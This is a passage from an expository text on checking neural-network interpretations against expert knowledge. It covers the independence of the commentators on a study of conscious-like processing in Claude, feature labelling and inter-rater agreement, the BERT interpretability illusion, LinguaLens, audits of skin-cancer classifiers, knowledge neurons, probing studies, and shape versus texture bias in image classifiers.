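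Hoel's last argument is that many other models behave much like Claude but may lack its three distinct bands of layers. He cites an early analysis of open models by someone at the company Prime Intellect, while cautioning that it is not his own work or an exact replication. Nanda's less tidy bands in Qwen point in the same direction, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that some models change more gradually and that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates the sharpness. The bands should therefore carry little weight. This doesn't settle whether those models have a shared working memory, which could fade in and out gradually, and swaps on open models would be a better test of that. (Hoel has a stake in the argument as well, since he is starting an organisation, Bicameral Labs, to develop better theories of consciousness.)

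The local-global test might help with the circularity. Neuroscientists can run it on patients who cannot speak, so it doesn't require a report. The result would not show whether Claude has experiences, but a failure would seriously weaken the comparison with people.

### How independent were the commentators?

Anthropic chose all the commentators and showed them drafts. Dehaene and Naccache were also judging a theory that they had developed. The theory remains disputed, and an adversarial test on human brains went partly against it. A finding that the same architecture appears by itself in a language model would help the theory considerably. Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark in consciousness research and say that rival theories offer fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for. That may be true, but proponents of the theory would be expected to think so. Gurnee and colleagues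 thank Michael Graziano, who works on the rival attention schema theory, for feedback, but the published commentaries include none from him.

Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary, which assesses whether Claude has a form of conscious processing. Most of the experiments examined a different version, and he and Naccache remain responsible for the text. But readers cannot tell which phrases or comparisons came from the model, so the commentary's enthusiasm should count for less.

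Butlin and Long had called for this kind of research in a 2023 survey, which may have made them sympathetic, but they still separated what the evidence supports from what it does not. Nanda's evidence is the most independent because he works for a competitor and is the only commentator who collected his own data. However, he could not repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

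These worries apply less to the tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed than to their opinions, since an ablation has the same effect whoever suggested it. But Anthropic's researchers worked out the details and ran the tests themselves, and the commentary does not record what result either side would have accepted as a failure. For example, Claude held two concepts at once but did somewhat worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache took this as a sign of limited capacity, but a sceptic could have taken it as evidence against a human-like bottleneck.

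## Asking experts to name and judge features

Dehaene and Naccache commented on one large claim about a whole model. Researchers more often need help with a smaller claim, the name of a single feature, and they may need it for thousands of features. At first, researchers named features themselves. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected individual neurons in an older kind of language model and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

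### From examples to a tested label

A careful labelling procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher runs many sentences through the model and selects some on which the feature is strongly active, some on which it is weakly active and some on which it is inactive.
2. The expert reads them, without knowing what the researcher expects, and writes a label that is specific enough to be wrong.
3. The expert uses the label to predict which new sentences will activate the feature, and the researcher compares the predictions with the activations.
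4. The researcher changes the feature while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as the label implies.

Suppose the first step gives these (invented) results for a unit:

| Activation | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | the children, these women, two nurses |
| 3 to 5 | the tables, some ideas, two sheep |
| 0 | the child, a table, the committee |

An expert who saw only the top row might well write "groups of people". The middle row suggests that the unit responds to plural nouns in general, though more strongly to nouns for people. "The committee" is also evidence against the first label, because it names a group of people and the unit does not respond to it.

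The third step shows whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Suppose the linguist predicts that the unit will be active on 50 of 100 new phrases, and it is active on 45 of those and on 15 of the others. The label's precision is the share of her predictions of activity that were right, 45 of 50, or 90%. Its recall is the share of active cases that she predicted, 45 of 60, or 75%. Low precision suggests that the label is too broad, and low recall suggests that it is too narrow.

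Researchers often skip the fourth step, but some accounts of meaning require it. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that a language model has no senses and does not use language as people do, so they define a feature's meaning in behaviourist terms, by its causal relations to the model's input and output text. On that view, a label that describes only the inputs gives at most half of the feature's meaning.

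### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that seeing only the strongest examples can mislead people. When they gave BERT questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. With a collection of novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set suggests a clear label for the unit, but the three labels have nothing in common.

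To see how general this was, they annotated sets of ten sentences from four collections. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or random sentences. Two annotators looked at each set without knowing which kind it was.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
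| Most active for a unit | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Most active for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| At random | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

For 23 of the 25 units, the annotators agreed on whether there was a pattern, but the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions also looked about as meaningful as units. So a clear pattern is not good evidence that a label is right, even if a second person sees it too.

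Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that BERT's activations for each collection lie in their own region, and the second is that sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a town are probably close together and may share an architectural style, but the style has nothing to do with being in the north, and in another town it would be different. The third reason is that people are quick to see patterns. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average.

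Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band for 23–30% of the pairs of a unit and a word. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing labels on several datasets. That should help with sparse autoencoder features too, since a feature that separates concepts better than a unit does can still get a label from an unrepresentative set of sentences. (A later dispute over "interpretability illusions", to which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, responded, concerns interventions on subspaces instead.)

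### Measuring agreement between judges

Two judges who both accept most labels will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each accepted labels at their usual rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. Suppose two linguists judge 100 labels:

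| | Second linguist accepts | Second linguist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First linguist accepts | 45 | 15 |
| First linguist rejects | 10 | 30 |

The two experts agree on 75 labels, so p_o is 0.75. The first accepts 60% and the second 55%, so by chance they would both accept 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the labels and both reject 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. That makes p_e 0.51, and kappa is 0.24/0.49, or about 0.49. The experts achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

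The correction for chance agreement can be large. If two judges accepted the same 90 of 100 labels and each accepted 5 that the other rejected, they would agree on 90% of labels, but kappa would be slightly below zero. This matters for labelling because judges who see ten similar sentences will say yes to most questions about whether the sentences have something in common.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took BERT's last-layer activations for about 210,000 words in news sentences and grouped them into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether the words in each cluster formed a meaningful group and, if so, gave it a label. After resolving their disagreements, they accepted 243 clusters (87%) as meaningful.

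Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.61 on whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 on whether it would still be meaningful after merging with its closest neighbour. A widely used scale classes both values as substantial agreement. But both questions were yes-or-no, so the values don't measure whether the annotators would have chosen the same names. The 87% would also be easier to interpret alongside a figure for random groups of words, since Bolukbasi's annotators sometimes found patterns in random sentences.

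The annotators' labels were mostly unlike a linguist's standard categories. Of 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling and similar surface properties, 10 word forms and only one syntax. BERT separated decimal numbers that were percentages from those that were sums of money, although a part-of-speech tagger gives both the same tag. Another cluster contained "Moms", "Granny", "housekeeper" and "Maid", which the annotators recognised as female roles. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with standard parts of speech, counting a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its words had the same tag. Only 30% of the clusters matched. With nine broader tags, 50% did.

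These labels don't show that BERT has little use for syntax. Dalvi and colleagues had removed function words such as "the" and "of", and every word that occurred more than ten times, so the annotators never saw much of the vocabulary that carries English grammar. The remaining labels also require different kinds of expertise, since a linguist is the right person to judge "superlative adjective" but has no special knowledge of ice-hockey teams.

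### How far linguists' judgements can be trusted

A linguist who writes test sentences for a label often relies only on her own sense of which sentences are acceptable. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A Comparison of Informal and Formal Acceptability Judgments*, checked how well this works for English. They randomly sampled 148 contrasts between a better and a worse sentence published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010, and collected judgements from 936 people without linguistic training. These judgements agreed with the published ones about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points.

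English may be a favourable case. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The Reliability of Acceptability Judgments Across Languages*, worried that judgements in other languages receive less scrutiny because fewer readers and reviewers can check them. They chose published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they found doubtful and tested them on a large number of speakers. About half did not replicate. Because they chose doubtful cases, this is not an overall error rate for Hebrew or Japanese. But it suggests that another linguist who speaks the language can pick out weak examples fairly well without an experiment, and Linzen and Oseki propose an open review system to do this.

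So a researcher who tests a plural feature on textbook English contrasts can probably trust one linguist's sentences, but for a language that few linguists speak, she should ask at least two linguists. Neither study covers judgements about whether a feature should be called "adjunct". Untrained speakers can't check those judgements, and they are the ones an expert's own theory is most likely to bias.

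### Labels written by language models

Even perfectly reliable experts would be too slow to review every feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov say a typical sparse autoencoder produces hundreds of thousands to millions of features. At five minutes each, a million features would take one linguist more than 40 years of full-time work.

Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a label. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The label's score was roughly the correlation between predicted and real activations, so this method automates the third step of the procedure. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a little over 1,000 received labels that scored at least 0.8. Labels by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms,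 which suggests that many of the neurons had no simple description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's most confident labels and found many errors. Interventions on the neurons had little or none of the effect that the labels implied.

The cost has since fallen sharply. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Accuracy remains a problem. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automated labels tend to be too broad, and tests them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Linguists have long experience in constructing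 near misses of this kind.

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, compared a language model's judgements directly with linguists'. They started from 145 textbook categories, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from past tense to politeness, and searched Llama-3.1-8B for sparse autoencoder features that matched. For each category they used 50 pairs of sentences, one with the category and one without it, and calculated two probabilities for each feature:

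- Sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the feature is on in the sentence with the category, given that it is off in the other.
- Necessity (PN) is the probability that it is off in the sentence without the category, given that it is on in the other.

Suppose a feature is off in 40 of the 50 sentences without the past tense, and on in the past-tense partners of 36 of those 40. PS is then 36/40, or 0.9. If the feature is on in 45 past-tense sentences in total, PN is 36/45, or 0.8. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either probability is low. Here it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.85. GPT-4o then judged which of the ten best features for each category actually encoded it.

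Three linguistics experts reviewed a sample of 290 features:

| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 120 | 1 |
| Experts reject | 10 | 159 |

The experts agreed with GPT-4o on 279 features, or 96%, which gives a kappa of about 0.92. They rejected 8% of the features that GPT-4o accepted, and accepted fewer than 1% of those it rejected. These counts contradict Jing and colleagues, who describe the experts as more lenient than GPT-4o and GPT-4o's acceptances as particularly reliable. It would be sensible to let GPT-4o discard features and have experts check only the ones it keeps, here 130 instead of 290. The counts give a single answer for the three experts, so they don't show how often the experts agreed with one another.

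The task was also easier than naming a feature from scratch, because GPT-4o's instructions included the category to look for. One worked example in those instructions pairs the category "adverbial suffix" with a feature active on "runs", and gives the sample answer "Highlights adverbial suffixes on verbs". A linguist would object, because the -s in "runs" marks the third person singular, whereas an adverbial suffix is one such as the -ly in "quickly". This example encourages GPT-4o to accept whatever category the researcher suggests.

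Some of the sentence pairs have a similar flaw. For suffixes that form verbs, one pair contrasts "He was able to stabilize the situation" with "He was able to stable the situation". The second sentence is ungrammatical, which violates the project's guidelines, so a feature that distinguishes the two might respond to the mistake rather than the suffix. The team wrote five pairs by hand for each category, had language models expand them to 50, and edited the results. Current models may well judge features better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a better judge can't fix a test whose sentences differ in both suffix and grammaticality.

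Jing and colleagues also tested their past-tense feature on near misses, which were sentences with other suffixes. The feature was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings -er, -ing, -less and -ness, which rules out "any suffix" as a label. Harder items would include "the painted door", which has an -ed but no past tense, and "she went", which is past tense but has no -ed.

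The interventions gave much weaker support. Jing and colleagues set features to zero or raised them to 10, and asked GPT-4o whether the category had become less or more prominent in the model's text. They used randomly chosen features as a control.

| Category | Less prominent at zero (control) | More prominent at 10 (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 48% (44%) | 12% (4%) |
| Linking verb | 48% (40%) | 52% (24%) |
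| Causality | 40% (36%) | 32% (20%) |
| Simile | 48% (52%) | 72% (52%) |
| Politeness | 44% (20%) | 60% (32%) |

With 50 trials, a difference of four percentage points is only two texts. Only politeness shows a clear effect in both directions, and for similes, removing random features worked slightly better than removing the simile features. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features control each category, so others compensate when one is removed. They used GPT-4o as the judge because, they say, human evaluators could not easily see the effect of changing one feature. The linguists confirmed what activates these features, but it is still unclear what most of the features do in the model.

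### Dermatologists and skin-cancer classifiers

The categories in LinguaLens came from textbooks, but DeGrave, Cai and colleagues let experts use their own words. Their study is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The researchers examined five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two of the programs were smartphone apps for consumers.

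For each program, the researchers trained a second network to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the program would rate as more benign and one that it would rate as more malignant. They designed the training so that this network would change only things that affected the rating. Two dermatologists then looked at the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences they saw. Together they reviewed thousands of images.

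Experts can judge such pairs only if the images look real, so dermatologists first removed those with visible defects. Image generators have since improved. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a later study of retinal images, ophthalmologists could hardly tell altered images from real ones.

For all five programs, the difference the dermatologists noted most often was darker pigmentation of the lesion. Four of the programs treated it as a sign of cancer, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm, an academic program, did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), a type of image not in its training data. Its kappa with the dermatologists on those images was negative. The dermatologists also listed features outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pinker background. An engineer might have noticed the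 pinker background, but would probably not have known that the guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't mention brown spots on the surrounding skin.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs and recording each program's output. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's rating by as much as 0.17 and raised that of Scanoma, one of the apps. Both changes were in the direction the dermatologists had observed. The researchers could not reliably change most other attributes, such as an irregular network of pigment, without changing something else, so the evidence for those labels comes only from the altered images that the dermatologists examined.

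The list of attributes also depends on what dermatologists notice. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a person can miss a subtle change that strongly affects a program. Agreement with experts is also not a measure of quality. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which images looked malignant, but other programs were more accurate.

In ordinary photographs, the dermatologists often noted darker skin around the lesion in the "malignant" versions, most of all for a program whose training images showed only light skin. The image generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so the pairs can't show whether the program responds to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. Photographs of the same lesions under different lighting would help separate the two effects.

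## When an interpretation contradicts established knowledge

When ModelDerm treated darker pigmentation as a sign that a lesion was harmless, the program was probably wrong, not the dermatologists. Other conflicts between an interpretation and an expert's knowledge are harder to settle, because an expert's prediction can fail even when the interpretation is right.

### Four explanations of a failed test

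Suppose a linguist predicts that the plural unit will be active at "the scissors" because the phrase takes a plural verb, but the unit stays at zero. This result has four possible explanations, each requiring a different follow-up test.

| Explanation | In this example | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interpretation is wrong | The unit responds to phrases that refer to several things | Try "the committee" | The unit is active |
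| The linking hypothesis is wrong | The network marks the number of "scissors" at a later word | Read the unit at every word of "the scissors on the desk" | The unit becomes active after "scissors" |
| The network differs from people | The network treats "scissors" as singular | Compare the verb it predicts with the verb speakers choose | The network prefers "is" and speakers prefer "are" |
| The accepted theory is wrong | "Scissors" is singular for many speakers | Ask a large number of speakers | Many choose "is" |

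The third explanation is compatible with the label, because a unit that encodes grammatical number should be inactive on "scissors" if the network treats the word as singular. The fourth needs evidence from people, because a network's behaviour can't refute a theory about speakers by itself, though such results have sometimes led experts to give up a claim.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A researcher who blames the linking hypothesis for every failure and revises it until the test passes can confirm almost any label, as can one who uses an over-flexible mapping. She should state a reason for each revision and then use the revised hypothesis to predict the results for new items.

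Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count. Suppose the researcher gives her label a probability of 0.6 before the test. If the label is right, the test still has a 0.3 chance of failing for one of the other three reasons. If the label is wrong, the chance of failure is 0.8, because a wrong label sometimes makes a correct prediction. After a failure, the probability that the label is right is

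P(right | fail) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36.

With a weaker linking hypothesis, the test might fail 60% of the time even if the label is right. The same calculation then gives 0.36/0.68, or about 0.53, so the failure hardly changes the probability that the label is right. A weak link also makes success less informative. Passing the first test would raise the probability to 0.84, but passing this one would raise it only to 0.75.

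If a second test with the same probabilities also fails, independently of the first, the label's probability drops from 0.36 to about 0.17. But if the second test relies on the same linking hypothesis and was bound to fail whenever the first did, the probability stays at 0.36. Testing the label in a different way is therefore usually better than adding more items of the same kind. All these numbers are guesses. The 0.3 is probably the most useful one to write down in advance, because after a failure people can easily convince themselves that it was 0.6 all along.

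### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a language model stores a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in a few "knowledge neurons", which are in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. When they set those neurons to zero, the correct answer became less likely and the probabilities of other words hardly changed.

Facts are awkward material for checking this claim, because there are endless false candidates for Canada's capital. Grammar provides a fixed alternative, since "Carl cures those horses" is correct and "Carl cures that horses" is not. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, therefore ran the search for knowledge neurons on minimal pairs of this kind. The search gives each neuron the score

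α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ,

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of the correct word when the neuron has the value w. Because only one neuron changes, the integral comes to P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching that neuron off. If "those" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.25 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

The search keeps the neurons that reach at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts. It then raises or lowers the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain. The small number is therefore partly a product of the search, and is not in itself evidence that the network concentrates anything in those neurons. Niu and colleagues also compared how far the threshold had to move for facts and for grammar, and the results were similar.

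Researchers found one neuron in BERT for plural determiners and another for singular ones. They identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that". They did not identify either neuron for determiners of the opposite number.

Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, which the search had more or less guaranteed. It also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, which is better evidence for the label "encodes grammatical number" because the search had not used those words. But "scattered" became less likely too, and it does not require a plural noun, as "scattered rioting" shows. It only tends to occur with plurals. The neuron seems to track which words occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

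The effect was also small. BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct determiner in each pair fell from 100% to 94.8% after the change, the largest drop in the four tests that Niu and colleagues report in detail.

A more powerful method, ROME, edits the network's parameters. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 it produced the intended answer at least 96% of the time, so the researchers looked at what else had changed. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. An edit that produced "The authors near the taxi drivers is" left sentences about pilots unchanged.

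The first of the four explanations fits these results best. "Stores the fact" was too strong a description of these neurons and edits, which affected particular wordings. The small fall to 94.8% is weak evidence for this, because other components may have compensated for the missing neurons. The failure with Rome could also mean that the network, unlike people, stores "Canada's capital" separately from "the country whose capital is Rome". The toothache example is stronger evidence, because the fact and the direction of the question stayed the same and only a synonym changed.

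Research on newer models supports part of the grammatical finding. The plural neuron in BERT had a stronger effect than the singular one, the same asymmetry that Solinsky and Pakhomov found. Niu and colleagues suspected that the plural is easier to detect because BERT often receives the ending of a plural noun as a separate token. This explanation is simpler than a "privative" feature, and testing irregular plurals such as "children" could help distinguish the two.

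The closest recent evidence about facts comes from experiments that swapped one country for another in Claude's activations. The swaps often failed, but they show that some internal representations affect answers to more than one kind of question. They changed activations while the model ran, so they don't show where it stores facts.

### Does BERT follow the classical order of linguistic analysis?

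Older language software often worked as a pipeline. It labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammatical structure, then who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers represent this information in the same order.

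They used eight labelling tasks. For each one they trained a series of probes, the first with access only to the input layer and each later probe with access to one more layer. The gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ), the score of the probe that can use layer ℓ minus the score of the one before it. They summarised each task by its "expected layer":

E = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

A second summary came from a probe that combined all the layers, with a learned weight for each. Tenney and colleagues concluded that parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference.

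A weakness of the formula is that small gains at late layers can raise the expected layer substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one task the probes gain 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 2. The expected layer is (8 + 4)/10, or 1.2. On a second task they gain 8 points at layer 1 and half a point at each of layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the expected layer is (8 + 25)/10, or 3.3. The second task looks much deeper, although on both tasks the probes make 8 of their 10 points of gain at layer 1.

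Something like this may have happened in BERT. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that for every task the gain was largest somewhere in the first four of 24 layers, and for six of the eight it was largest in the first. They then calculated how well each summary matched the classical order:

| Measure | Correlation with the classical order | p-value |
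|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.93 | 0.0005 |
| Average layer by learned weights | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| How concentrated a task's gains are in a few layers | −0.87 | 0.005 |

The first row supports the pipeline and the second does not. The third suggests another reading, in which information about meaning is spread more evenly across the layers but does not come later. With only eight tasks, the two readings are hard to tell apart. Niu and colleagues call the claim "at best, inconclusive".

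They also re-examined a study by Jawahar and colleagues, who had concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The τ between the type of task and its best layer was 0.60 for all ten tasks, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks (sentence length and which words occur). The best layer often outperformed others only slightly. On the tense task, for example, layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 percentage points.

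A linguist might also have objected that the "semantic" tasks included tense and the number of the subject and object, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably matters of grammar. If so, overlap between the "syntactic" and "semantic" tasks is weak evidence about whether BERT separates grammar from meaning.

They then built a probe that learns which words to use as well as which layers, and trained it from 20 random starting points. The layers it relied on most varied between sentences and starting points, but the words were much more stable and usually made linguistic sense. The probe used the verb or its ending for tense, and the subject for the subject's number. BERT therefore seems to organise this information in a way a linguist would recognise, although layer depth is a poor guide to it. However, researchers disagree about whether the weights in such a probe reliably show what matters.

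The second explanation fits this dispute best. The linking hypothesis, that a task's average layer shows when the network carries out that step of the analysis, is doubtful. Tenney and colleagues themselves noted that a probe does not show how a network uses the information the probe finds, and they described exceptions to the order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city and switched to a sports team only after labelling it as the thing that somebody "smoked".

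An intervention would be a better test of the pipeline. If BERT depends on part-of-speech information to work out semantic roles, removing that information in an early layer should damage its representation of semantic roles, while removing semantic-role information should have little effect on its representation of parts of speech.

The theory was also less strict than the dispute implies. Niu and colleagues trace the idea of separate stages through linguistics and psychology, and find that its proponents soon described the stages as a convenient simplification. A network that mixes the stages contradicts a strict version of the theory that few experts held. More recent models show some evidence of order by depth, such as the bands of layers that Gurnee and colleagues describe in Claude. Those bands concern which concepts the model can report, so they are not evidence for the linguistic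 pipeline.

### Can a probe read the grammar of nonsense?

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. Linguists use it to show that grammar is distinct from meaning. The two are hard to separate in ordinary sentences such as "The dog chased the ball", because anyone who knows what dogs and balls are can guess which one did the chasing. A probe that seems to read grammar from a network may therefore be relying on meaning.

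In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether syntactic probes rely only on grammar, using sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with known grammatical structures and replaced many of the words with invented ones that had the right endings. For example, "the dogs chase a ball" might become "the provs smurb a drelt". The structure stays the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

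They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Each probe predicts the distance between two words, counted in steps along a diagram of the sentence's grammatical links. They scored one probe by the share of links it got right, and its average score over the three models fell by 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points. That baseline used information about individual words and their positions, but not about how the words combine.

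They scored the other probe by how well its distances correlated with the true ones. For this probe, the best baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence the links most common in sentences of its length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next one.

Such crude baselines do so well because these probes test a simplified grammar, in which links have no labels or directions. A five-word sentence then has only 5³, or 125, possible structures, and some are far more common than others. With 36 labels and directed links, the same sentence would have 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. Even a very high score on the simplified task would therefore be modest evidence of grammatical knowledge.

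The drops in accuracy contradict the linking hypothesis that a probe's accuracy on ordinary sentences measures grammar alone. They do not show that BERT lacks grammar, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say so too. The probes were trained on sentences in which meaning was a useful clue, so they may have used it even if a purely grammatical signal was also available. Invented words may also reach the model as unfamiliar fragments, which would make any task harder.

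Training a probe on nonsense sentences and testing it on new nonsense sentences would help to separate these possibilities. If this probe did well, the original training data caused the earlier poor results. If it also did badly, the network itself probably combines grammar with meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to run this experiment but did not have enough invented words.

Later results suggest that the network does mix grammar with meaning. For example, Blank's attention heads are sensitive to plausibility, and the filler-gap direction is sensitive to animacy. People also mix the two, so a network that did so would not necessarily differ from them, although a purely grammatical label would not fit it.

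### Do image classifiers rely on shape or texture?

Young children who learn a new word for an object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour or material is different. Developmental psychologists call this a shape bias. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested for it in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

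The researchers used sets of three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). They showed the network the second and third pictures with invented names and checked which name it gave the first. A shape bias of 1 means the network always chose the object of the same shape, and 0.5 means it had no preference. The network's shape bias was 0.68 on photographs from the psychologists' own experiments and 0.97 on photographs the researchers collected from the web. The 0.68 comes from only ten sets of objects, each shown on five backgrounds.

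A year later, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reported an apparently opposite result. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The researchers combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, then had people and networks classify the images. People mostly went by shape, but the standard network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for a cat with an elephant's skin.

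These two findings are compatible. Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour, while Geirhos and Michaelis tested it against texture, and a network could prefer texture to shape and shape to colour. "The network has a shape bias" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the alternative to shape, just as "the unit encodes number" was incomplete without saying whose number.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the experiment with combined images for three reasons:

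- The borrowed texture often included colours and parts of the other object's outline.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more evidence for the texture than for the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes and may have encouraged them to think about shape.

They also argue that when cues conflict, a network may choose the more noticeable cue rather than the one it depends on in normal pictures. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 3 × 3 for overall shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. They smoothed out texture with a filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted the altered images into 16 categories, with the people choosing from written names. The figures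 below give accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
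| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The claim about training is well supported, because the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture. The claim about local shape requires comparing figures across a row, and the operations were not equally strong. The researchers measured that the texture filter left about half of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. A stronger texture filter might have reduced performance more, though it would also have blurred the shapes.

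Comparing people and networks within a column is fairer, because they saw the same images. People lost 2% of their accuracy when texture was reduced, and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. That network still seems to rely on texture more than people do, which preserves part of the original claim. It also relies on local shape much more than people do.

Two explanations remain in this case. The linking hypothesis, that a network's choice between conflicting cues reveals what it relies on, was too simple. The older networks also differ from people, although the difference is broader than a preference for texture. None of these experiments tested children, so they don't challenge the theory about children.

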